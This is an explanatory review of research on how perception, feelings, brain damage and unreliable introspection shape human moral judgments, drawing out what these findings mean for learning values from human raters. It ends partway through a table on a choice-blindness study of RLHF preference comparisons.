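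Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports that the effect of slow motion weakened but persisted when people knew how much time had really passed. In four more experiments with 2,737 people, Caruso and colleagues found that watching the footage both at normal speed and in slow motion also reduced the effect without eliminating it.

The researchers used their results to simulate 1,000 juries of twelve. After regular-speed video, 39 juries would have unanimously favored conviction before any discussion, compared with 150 after slow motion. If jurors decide independently, these figures imply that about 76 percent of individuals favor conviction after regular-speed video and about 85 percent after slow motion. This nine-point bias produces a nearly fourfold difference in unanimous juries because all twelve jurors must agree.

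The effect may not extend to experts. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, showed 80 elite English soccer officials 60 incidents from leagues outside England, at full speed or quarter speed. On average, the officials called the contact deliberate 53.8 percent of the time after slow motion and 56.3 percent after full speed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Slow motion did change their decisions, making incidents that had earned a yellow card look less serious and those that had earned a red card look more serious, so the officials could tell the two apart more easily.

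Mather and Breivik note that the original football experiment used a single tackle and participants recruited online. Their own comparison is also limited, because every clip lasted six seconds and so the full-speed clips showed more of what came before and after the contact. An earlier study, *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, did find that referees tended to give heavier sanctions in slow motion, especially for high-impact tackles. Slow motion can evidently make an act look more deliberate, but how often seems to depend on the viewer and the incident.

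Viewers presumably notice that a replay is slow, but they may not notice that its speed has affected their opinion of the person in it. Whether the extra blame is an error or reflects something the viewer cares about is a separate question. Soccer's rule-makers address the problem by advising officials to use slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge the intensity of an offense.

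### What a glance is enough for

In *Moral Thin-Slicing*, De Freitas and Hafri (2022) showed people pictures of social interactions for under a tenth of a second, and people reliably identified the moral transgressions. In the version published in a psychology journal in 2024, the researchers describe these snap judgments as surprisingly consistent with judgments that people made without a time limit.

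In four studies, De Freitas and Hafri traced the ability to make moral judgments by sight to two pieces of information that people extracted quickly and independently of each other: who acted on whom, and how harmful the action was. A viewer needs little more than these two facts to judge a picture of one person kicking another.

The picture stayed on the screen for a tenth of a second, but people could keep thinking after it disappeared. The result therefore shows how little people need to see to make the judgment, but not how long the judgment takes. It also depends on the transgression being visible. If one person takes a wallet out of another's bag, an observer can't see whose wallet it is.

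Everyday dilemmas often depend on facts of that sort, and where people look seems to matter less. In *Visual encoding of social cues predicts sociomoral reasoning*, Garon, Lavallée and colleagues (2018) tracked the eyes of 60 people as they worked through 16 dilemmas shown in pictures, such as whether to keep the money in a wallet that a stranger has dropped. How people looked at the scenes did not predict their decisions, but the number of times they fixed their eyes on social cues such as faces predicted how mature their justifications were, on a scale that ranks fear of punishment low and a general right to property high.

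Garon and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers influenced moral choices by controlling when people had to answer. People were more likely to choose an option if they had to answer while looking at it. When Newell and Le Pelley (2018) tried the technique, however, it biased simple perceptual judgments but not complex moral ones.

### Moral pop-out

Some psychologists have proposed that morality affects perception even earlier, by influencing what people become aware of. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) flashed strings of letters on a screen and asked whether each one was a word. When the timing made the letters hard but not impossible to read, people correctly identified moral words more often than other words. Gantman and Van Bavel named this the moral pop-out effect.

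Firestone and Scholl (2015) objected that recognizing a word takes memory as well as vision. Moral words such as "punishment" and "victim" are related in meaning, so reading one makes the next easier to retrieve. This effect, called semantic priming, should work for any set of related words. When Firestone and Scholl repeated the procedure with words about fashion, such as "pajamas" and "stiletto", those words popped out too. This suggests that the moral words may have popped out because they were related, not because human vision is specially tuned to morality.

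Gantman, Van Bavel and colleagues studied the question again in 2020 by recording electrical activity from the scalp. Brain responses to words and non-words began to differ about 200 milliseconds after the letters appeared, and responses to moral and other words began to differ about 100 milliseconds later. The researchers argue that this second difference arises too early to come from later memory processing or from preparing a response, and they found that differences in how emotionally arousing the words were could not explain it.

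The recordings are only a partial answer because, although they show that the brain distinguishes moral words quickly, a word made easier to retrieve by earlier words might also produce a different response within 300 milliseconds. The pajamas result is still stronger evidence, since it shows that the original method can produce pop-out without any moral content.

Using pictures avoids the problem of related words. In *Automatic detection of moral information*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity from 20 students in China who were watching a small cross at the center of a screen for changes. Behind the cross, pictures of people helping or harming others appeared for 300 milliseconds each. In some sequences the helping pictures were common and the harming ones rare, and in others the reverse. This let the researchers compare the brain's response to the same pictures when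 they were rare and when they were common. Many simple visual differences between the helping and harming pictures therefore could not explain a difference in response.

Between 100 and 250 milliseconds after a picture appeared, pictures of harming produced a stronger response when they were rare (5.35 microvolts against 4.87), but pictures of helping did not. From 300 to 400 milliseconds, rarity strengthened the response to both. The students' task made no detectable difference to these effects, even when it required them to attend to the pictures.

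Sun and colleagues note that their sequences included no neutral pictures for comparison and that scenes of harm often contain blood or injury, so the early response could be a reaction to threat or to anything unpleasant. They did not systematically check whether students had noticed the moral content. They also distinguish detecting a change from judging it, because the brain can register that something bad has appeared without the person deciding who is to blame.

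### Reading moral categories from the visual cortex

In *MoralNet*, Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) looked for moral categories in photographs and then in the brain. They trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to sort photographs into ten categories from Moral Foundations Theory. The theory divides moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. The correct category for each photograph was the one most human raters had chosen.

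The finished network, MoralNet, classified 27.4 percent of 589 new photographs correctly. Guessing evenly among ten categories would give 10 percent. A simpler program given only the objects that the original AlexNet had found in each photograph reached 23.6 percent. The difference is about 22 photographs, so most of the information MoralNet could use was probably which objects were present. Programs that used only colors or coarse visual patterns had little success.

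The team also scanned 30 people as they made moral judgments about 120 of the photographs. The researchers trained another program to distinguish between pairs of categories using activity in the occipital lobe, the region at the back of the brain that processes vision. It did better than chance for every pair when tested on people whose scans had not been used to train it. The activity also predicted the responses of MoralNet's final layer, with an average correlation of 0.19, about 80 percent of the highest value that noise in the data would allow. Lauer and colleagues call their results preliminary.

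A decoder can succeed in telling moral categories apart from activity in the visual cortex even if the visual cortex makes no moral judgments. The decoder uses any difference in activity that goes along with the categories. If pictures of degradation often contain dirt and pictures of care often contain children, a decoder can separate the two using a brain region that responds to dirt and children but doesn't represent anything as degrading or caring. MoralNet shows that a photograph contains some information about its moral category. Any system that preserves enough of the photograph will also preserve that information, whether or not the system uses it to make moral judgments.

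Timing is another difficulty, because brain scans of this kind measure blood flow, which changes over seconds, while people recognize a scene in a fraction of a second. Regions involved in emotion or reasoning have time to send signals back to the visual cortex, so part of what the decoder detects there may come from a judgment made elsewhere. Even if the decoder can detect a pattern of activity, the rest of the brain may not use it.

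A better test would keep the picture the same and change its meaning. Researchers could tell some people that a man in a photograph is taking back his own wallet and others that he is stealing it. If activity in the visual cortex stayed the same while the judgments changed, the judgments would have to depend on something else. If the activity changed as well, the researchers would still need to find out whether it changed before the judgment or because of it.

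### Is wrongness seen or inferred?

Philosophers have argued about the same step, from the facts of a scene to its wrongness. In a well-known example from Harman (1977), someone turns a corner and finds a group of young people who have poured gasoline on a cat and are setting it alight. The witness seems to see that this is wrong rather than work it out. Moral perceptualists hold that such experiences can be real perceptions of wrongness. In *Moral Perception*, Gonzalez Arias defines their claim as the view that perception can represent moral properties such as being right or wrong.

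In *Moral Perception* (2013), Audi argues that people can perceive an act's wrongness by perceiving the features that make it wrong, much as they perceive a man's anger by seeing his face and hearing his voice. He grants that they do not see wrongness the way they see color.

Väyrynen, in *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2018), thinks a habitual inference explains these cases better. The witness infers from the flames and the cat's suffering that the act is wrong, but she has made this kind of inference so often that she does not notice it. One attraction of this view is that people need the inference anyway to judge acts they have not seen. Someone who only reads about the cat is just as sure that burning it was wrong.

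Vance and Werner argue more modestly in *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022) that attention is sensitive to features that make a moral difference, even if wrongness itself never appears in experience. A considerate host, for example, may notice at once the one guest nobody is talking to. Hutton objects in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (2023) that noticing the right features does not amount to moral knowledge. The host also needs a way to recognize that the features matter, and Hutton thinks emotions provide it.

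The experiments do not settle whether Audi or Väyrynen is right. Both views allow fast verdicts without conscious reasoning, so a correct answer after a tenth of a second fits either. The wallet example favors Väyrynen, because the verdict depends on ownership, which nobody can see. A perceptualist can reply that knowledge changes what people perceive, as a birdwatcher learns to see a hawk where others see a speck. It is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish perception shaped by knowledge from very fast inference.

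A weaker claim has better evidence and matters more for value learning: people's moral judgments draw on perceptual inputs whose sources they do not notice. Someone who has watched the slow replay of the shooting can say that the gunman meant to kill, but she probably cannot report that the speed of the video helped convince her. Anyone who learned from her verdict alone would think it was entirely about the gunman.

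## Feelings and bodily states in moral judgment

Slow motion affects a viewer's verdict by changing what she sees, but her own body may also affect it. She might judge the gunman more harshly because the room smells foul or because the shooting makes her feel sick. If such reactions help produce moral judgments, a learner without a body lacks part of what produces them in the people it learns from.

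The claim that moral judgment depends on the body may mean any of three things. One is that passing bodily states shift judgments of unrelated matters, as when a bad smell makes a theft seem worse. Psychologists call feelings from such unrelated sources incidental affect. Another is that feelings about the act itself, called integral affect, shape the judgment of it. The third is that a person who lacks the capacity for such feelings cannot judge normally. Evidence against one of these claims does not refute the others. For example, smells might have no effect on moral judgment even if people must feel something about cruelty to condemn it.

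### Foul smells and bitter drinks

Disgust is convenient for experiments because people can feel it when nobody has done anything wrong, whereas anger usually comes with the belief that somebody has. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes a set of experiments that the psychologist Simone Schnall and three colleagues published in 2008. The researchers disgusted people by releasing a foul-smelling novelty spray, seating them at a filthy desk, having them write about a disgusting experience, or showing them a clip from the film *Trainspotting* of an addict searching a foul public toilet for his drugs. Disgusted participants rated various misdeeds as more wrong than other participants did. But with the desk, the writing task and the film, the effect appeared only in people who tend to pay close attention to their internal bodily states.

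The usual explanation is misattribution. Someone made queasy by a bad smell while reading about a theft does not notice where the feeling comes from, and takes it as information about the theft. If so, the effect should disappear when the source is obvious. Schnall and colleagues used this to explain the failure of a pilot study in which people put an arm into a disgusting goo. But one of the largest effects in the field came from a bitter drink, even though people who had just swallowed it presumably knew why they felt disgusted.

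If disgust makes people's moral judgments harsher, feeling clean might make them milder. Schnall and two other colleagues reported this effect in a second 2008 paper. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan, 2014) repeated both experiments from that paper with many more people. In one, some participants unscrambled sentences containing words about cleanliness, while others unscrambled sentences without such words. In the other, participants watched the *Trainspotting* scene and half then washed their hands.

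Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported in 2011 that people who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged misdeeds much more harshly than people who drank water or fruit punch. In a larger project, *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues combined eleven new studies that followed the original procedure. Participants read six short stories, including one about a man who eats his dead dog and one about a politician who takes bribes.

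The table gives each effect as d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. A negative d means milder judgments.

| Comparison | Original result | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Words about cleanliness or neutral words | −0.60 (40 people) | −0.01 (208 people) |
| Washing hands or not after a disgusting film | −0.85 (43 people) | 0.01 (126 people) |
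| Bitter drink or water | 1.09 | about 0.10 |
| Bitter drink or sweet drink | 1.22 | about −0.05 |

The original drink experiment had 57 participants in all and the repetitions had 1,137. (The two approximate figures follow from the test statistics that Ghelfi and colleagues published.)

People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.4 for water. Yet on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 100, the average rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. In one analysis of individual ratings, the bitter-drink group was reliably harsher than the water group, but disgust is a poor explanation for that difference because the sweet-drink group was just as harsh.

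The replications had weaknesses too. Johnson and colleagues had participants wash their hands outside the room where they made their judgments, whereas in the original study the sink was inside the room. In the drink studies, a person's ratings of the six stories were not strongly correlated, which makes small effects harder to detect. Neither problem is likely to have hidden effects as large as the original ones.

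### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis pooled 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, that caused incidental disgust before or during a moral judgment. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, the typical disgusted person is harsher than about 54 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if disgust had no effect. An experiment would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, and the original cleanliness experiments had about 20 in each group.

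Even 0.11 may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. Landy and Goodwin applied the trim-and-fill correction to the published results. Without publication bias, the results of small studies should scatter evenly above and below the average. These were lopsided, so the procedure added ten results that seemed to be missing, and the average fell to −0.01. Any such correction is partly a guess about studies nobody has seen, but this one is consistent with the low average of the unpublished experiments that Landy and Goodwin obtained.

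They also suspect that many of the experiments caused more than disgust. A participant at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the researchers who put her there, and a viewer of *Trainspotting* may disapprove of the addict. Disapproval could carry over to the next judgment even if disgust had no effect. They therefore treat 0.11 as an upper bound on the effect of disgust.

Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) report a much larger effect size in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*. They use g, which is almost the same measure as d.

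| Studies | Number | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Landy and Goodwin: all | 50 | 0.11 |
| Landy and Goodwin: published only | 31 | 0.17 |
| Salvo and colleagues: all | 101 | 0.40 |
| Salvo and colleagues: passing disgust | 61 | 0.30 |
| Salvo and colleagues: lasting sensitivity to disgust | 40 | 0.54 |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of studies. Salvo and colleagues used only published work, and 49 of their studies were correlational, meaning the researchers measured disgust and moral attitudes without changing either. Many of these measured how easily people are disgusted in general. People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found an average correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people, equivalent to a d of about 0.47.

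But this correlation does not show that feeling disgusted makes anyone harsher. Landy and Goodwin point out that strict people may instead be more alert to body odor and dog mess, and so feel disgusted more often. Landy and Piazza, in *Re-Evaluating Moral Disgust*, add that sensitivity to other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that disgust sensitivity predicts nonmoral ones. Some people may simply react strongly and give extreme ratings.

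The 61 studies of passing disgust still average 0.30, nearly twice Landy and Goodwin's figure for published experiments. Some of this difference probably comes from other decisions by Salvo and colleagues, who counted political and religious attitudes as well as judgments of particular acts. When a study covered several kinds of wrongdoing, they chose one on theoretical grounds. Their list of studies includes the original bitter-drink experiment but not its eleven repetitions. They acknowledge that leaving out unpublished work could have biased their results, and that the studies may have differed too much to compare. For example, the 21 studies of cleaning averaged zero, while 17 studies that used tastes, smells and other sensory stimuli averaged 0.41.

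Landy (2025), in *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?*, describes a debate that is still unresolved, with several possible resolutions. The replications deserve the most weight in that debate because the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported the results whichever way they came out. A more recent pair of experiments, *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*, also found substantial evidence of no effect, the larger with 510 people. Passing disgust probably changes moral judgments very little, if at all. These findings are weaker evidence about the effects of fatigue or distress in paid raters, which can last much longer than a bad taste.

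### Feelings about the act itself

Feelings about an act are harder to study because they occur at the same time as the judgment. Salvo and colleagues pooled 78 studies of whether wrongdoing disgusts people and found an average effect of 0.55. That is good evidence that people report or show disgust at wrongdoing, but the disgust may result from the judgment rather than contribute to it. People also say "disgusted" when they mean "angry".

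Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment that set disgust against sympathy. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) asked people about dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. People's beliefs about which choice would cause less harm predicted their verdicts better than whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. This suggests that the stronger feeling did not simply determine the verdict.

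A more direct test is to weaken the feeling and leave the act unchanged. Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel (2019), in *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments*, did this with ginger, which reduces nausea. In the first of four studies, ginger made people less disgusted by things such as bodily fluids. In the second and fourth, it made them judge purity violations less harshly. These are acts, such as breaking sexual or food taboos, that people condemn as defiling. In the third, ginger removed the tendency of people who were more aware of their bodily sensations to judge such acts more harshly than others did.

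These results suggest that nausea caused by thinking about an act can make the act seem worse. But the effect appeared only for purity violations of moderate severity, as the team had predicted, and it took a different form in the third study. Purity violations often involve something physically revolting, so ginger may weaken a reaction to the corpse or bodily fluid in the story without affecting how people judge fraud. All four studies also came from one team. The bitter-drink finding once looked more impressive than the ginger finding does now, and a large replication by other laboratories would be more informative than further variations by the same team.

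In an article adapted for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Tracy draws on the work to advise readers to "reach for a ginger ale" before condemning something that cannot harm anyone. Her advice implies that nausea influences moral judgment but shouldn't.

Reactions to harm are harder to dismiss in this way. Researchers can measure them through skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people with stronger skin responses to a dilemma are less willing to approve of harming one person for the greater good. This is also a correlation, but studies of people with brain damage can show what happens when the bodily response is largely missing.

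### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps produce emotions. All six had abnormally weak skin responses to disturbing pictures and reduced empathy, guilt and embarrassment, but their intelligence was largely intact. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

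Everyone answered questions about 50 written scenarios. In 21 of them, participants had to say whether they would directly harm someone. Eight of these were easy because nearly everyone in the comparison groups refused. One of the eight involved abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The other 13 divided people, including one about smothering one's baby to save several other people.

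The six patients always refused in the easy scenarios, as others did. In all 13 hard scenarios, they were more willing to agree to the harm than either comparison group. Their odds of agreeing were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage. If half of healthy people agreed to an act, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 82 percent of the patients agreed. The patients answered normally when the harm was less personal, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one.

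Koenigs and colleagues call these answers utilitarian, after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. They suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favor of saving as many as possible. Knowing the first rule is enough to judge a case where only that rule applies. But when the two rules conflict, most people also feel horror at smothering a baby, and the patients had little of that feeling to weigh against the number of lives saved.

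Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the scenarios did not involve this conflict. Five moral philosophers sorted the scenarios by content for them and classified only 48 percent of the personal ones as a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option. In a published reply, Koenigs and colleagues reanalyzed their data using the philosophers' classification. The patients gave the utilitarian answer 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for healthy people and 49 percent for people with other brain damage. The patients had not become generally selfish or indifferent to rules, since in scenarios that set self-interest against duty they agreed to the self-interested act only 6 percent of the time, no different from the other groups.

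Six patients is a very small sample, but other teams have found the same pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites nine other studies of people with this damage, frontal head injuries, or a dementia that affects the frontal lobes. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, approved of utilitarian options less often than others did. Their skin responses also showed more emotional arousal.

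Whether missing emotion changes the patients' answers is less certain. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. People with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than others, although accepting would leave them better off. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a simple loss of emotional response cannot explain both these refusals and the patients' answers. Koenigs and colleagues reply that these patients feel little concern for other people but control their own frustration poorly. That is plausible, but an explanation that allows for both too little and too much emotion is harder to test.

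The damage affects more than emotion. A review of such cases, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, describes patients who judge acts mainly by their outcome and neglect intent, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts to do harm. They may have trouble considering anything not in front of them, such as another person's intention or the future.

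Healthy people can give utilitarian answers for other reasons. Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Cold or calculating?*, linked some of these answers to a weaker emotional aversion to harming. Patil, Kool and colleagues (2021) ran eight studies and found that people who reason more also tend to favor the utilitarian option. A utilitarian answer alone therefore does not show that someone feels too little. An unusual answer is also not necessarily wrong, since many philosophers would defend the patients' choices.

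### Judging pain without having felt it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt pain normally, even from a burn or a broken bone. Their judgments of other people's pain show how much people can understand about a feeling they have never had.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues had people with this condition rate the pain of others. The patients' ratings of painful situations described in words were similar to other people's, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they gave lower and more variable ratings and felt less aversion. Among the patients, but not the comparison group, people with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings.

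Danziger and two colleagues later scanned the brains of people with the condition as they watched painful scenes. According to the British Psychological Society, patients who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire showed more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. The comparison group showed no such relationship. The researchers suggest that the patients work out another person's pain by taking that person's point of view, whereas most people partly simulate it with their own sensory systems.

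Experiments with painkillers suggest that people with normal sensation do use their own pain to judge other people's. The Association for Psychological Science's *'I Feel Your Pain'* describes studies by Claus Lamm in which some participants took a fake painkiller. They rated electric shocks they received as less painful than other participants did, and their ratings were similarly lower when they watched someone else receive a shock. Their beliefs about the pill might have influenced both ratings, although they had no reason to think the other person had taken it.

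These studies measured judgments of pain rather than wrongness, but how wrong an act is often depends partly on how much it hurts someone. A person who has never felt pain can evidently judge it correctly from a description or a facial expression, but may underestimate the harm without either. The patients had also spent their lives among people who wince, cry out and talk about what hurts, so they could learn about pain without feeling it.

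### How much of the embodiment claim survives

The best-supported version of the claim is that feelings about an act contribute to how people judge it, and that a weakened capacity for those feelings changes people's answers to some hard questions. The evidence does not show that moral judgment in general requires such feelings. People with ventromedial prefrontal damage condemned abandoning a baby as firmly as anyone else.

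The body's role in moral judgment is less clear than emotion's. Ventromedial damage weakens bodily responses, but it also impairs other abilities that moral judgment depends on. The ginger studies tested the body's role more directly, and found that ginger affected judgments of only a narrow class of acts. Predicting a feeling may not require a body, since vision models can predict many of the feelings that pictures cause in people.

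When a system learns from human choices, the effects of incidental feelings, such as those caused by a bad smell or a headache, should mostly average out over many raters and days. Integral feelings, such as horror at smothering a baby, arise whenever the act is in question, so they leave a regular pattern in people's choices that the system could learn. But this pattern is visible only in certain cases. In the eight easy scenarios, people with severely reduced emotions gave the same answers as everyone else, so a system trained only on those answers could not learn what the two groups would do when the choice was hard.

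## What people can report about their own judgments

When people explain a choice, they often give reasons that had little to do with it, as psychologists have found in half a century of testing. A system that learns from people's choices could also learn from their written explanations, such as those raters gave for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. These would recover much of what a label alone leaves out, but only if they were accurate. Some researchers go further and argue that many choices express no preference at all, a claim that needs separate evidence.

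### Reasons a stranger could guess

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

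In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked him and found his accent irritating. They said the accent had made them like him less, but their dislike had made them rate the accent worse. A rater who says she preferred a reply because it was well organized could be making the same mistake.

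Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, without consulting any memory of how they chose. For example, people might say they liked a pair of stockings for its sheerness rather than its place on a table, because sheerness is a more plausible reason. On this theory, people's explanations are right whenever the real cause is also a plausible one, and an outsider's explanations should be just as accurate.

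Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis center. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. People who had not seen the file guessed what the effects would be. The table gives the correlations.

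| Quality rated | Readers' reports with the actual effects | Readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggest that an explanation shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, we learn little about a particular rater from her written reason if a stranger or a language model could have produced it from the two replies alone.

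Each of these correlations is based on only five details, and critics who reanalyzed the data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They acknowledge that some people may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking silly, and that their studies do not show that people can never report such influences accurately.

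### Moral dumbfounding

A moral judgment may seem to have no reasons behind it. In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told 31 students a story about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister who have sex once on vacation. They use two forms of birth control, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. When students disapproved, an interviewer rebutted their objections, for example by pointing out that no harm had come of it. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that the share of students who thought the siblings' behavior was OK rose only from 20 to 32 percent. Many of the others admitted that they could not explain their verdict but said they just knew the act was wrong.

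Haidt and his colleagues used the term "moral dumbfounding" for cases where people stubbornly keep a moral judgment without having reasons for it. In Haidt's view, a flash of revulsion produces the judgment, and people look for reasons afterward.

Royzman and colleagues argue that the students did have reasons, but that the interviewer had ruled them out. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average was 25. They then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as Haidt's team. Of the 21 who disapproved, 15 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 doubted that the siblings would escape bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, and all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had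 felt pressure to drop them or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm occurred.

In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reasons for their judgment. Only 14 students both believed the story was harmless and held that harmless acts are acceptable. Four of the 14 had disapproved of the siblings, and after interviews only one still disapproved and could not or would not resolve the contradiction. The researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, although 39 of those students did not hold both beliefs and so could not have counted as dumbfounded.

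The study is good evidence that Haidt was wrong to treat silence in his interviews as a lack of reasons. It is weaker evidence that the reasons produced the judgments, because someone who recoils from the story may conclude from her own reaction that the siblings will suffer. Royzman and colleagues grant that people may infer harm from wrongness. They found that disgust no longer predicted disapproval once they accounted for beliefs about the relationship, but they measured disgust six weeks after the students had judged the siblings.

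One finding that supports Haidt's view comes from a study described as unpublished in *lecture 03 handout*, a set of teaching notes. People who did a distracting task while making their judgments were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts stayed the same. If the result holds up, the verdict does not depend on a conscious search for reasons, although it may still depend on beliefs about harm that come to mind without one.

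### Defending a choice one did not make

Another way to test people's explanations is to ask them to explain a choice they never made. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter usually then handed them the picture they had chosen and asked why they chose it. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other picture instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants showed no sign of noticing 87 percent of these swaps at the time, and 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

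How often people notice a swap depends on what they are choosing between. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 percent of swaps between neutral faces but 18 percent of swaps between sad ones.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the method to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some statements concerned current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper came off onto the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some statements. For example, "forbidden" became "permitted", but the participant's rating stayed the same. The experimenter then asked the participant to read out some answers and explain them.

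Participants caught 47 percent of the reversals, including those they mentioned only afterward. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unmistakably for the opposite of their stated view at least once. The undetected reversals were sizable, moving an opinion by 4.4 points on average. People with stronger opinions caught more reversals, but participants still missed 31 percent of the reversals of answers they had placed at the end of the scale.

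These results also challenge Haidt's theory. As Hall and colleagues point out, a person with a strong gut feeling against surveillance should have felt that something was wrong when she defended it.

Someone who defends the opposite of an opinion she gave a few minutes earlier may still have a real opinion. She may have a considered view on Israel and Hamas, misremember which box she ticked, and know the arguments on both sides well enough to give either. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that such opinions are not real, because that would mean about half of Swedes have no opinion on the most prominent moral issues in the news.

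She may also have noticed the change and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this possibility in two computer experiments. In the first, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two color photographs and then sometimes had to explain a choice they had not made. They reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants looked at a sheet showing all the photographs and correctly identified 83 percent of the swaps they had not reported. Nine of the ten people who had never objected said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Others had assumed they had pressed the wrong key.

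The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as the original studies had, and people later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had not reported. Some of these identifications could be lucky guesses or inferences made after the fact. Participants' pupils widened more when they saw a swapped picture than when they saw their real choice, even on trials where they said nothing. But pupil widening is a sign of surprise or effort, and doesn't prove that the person knew what had happened. Grassi and colleagues have shown that failing to report a swap is a poor measure of failing to notice it, though people in their experiment with faces may really have missed some of the swaps.

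### Swapped choices in an RLHF task

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the kind of comparison used to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from a dataset released by Bai and colleagues. After some choices, a new page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. It did not show the other reply or whether the participant had picked A or B.

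Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps. One participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page instead showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

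Wu sorted the 200 justifications by which reply they described, using several language models as coders and checking their classifications by hand.

| What the justification described | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
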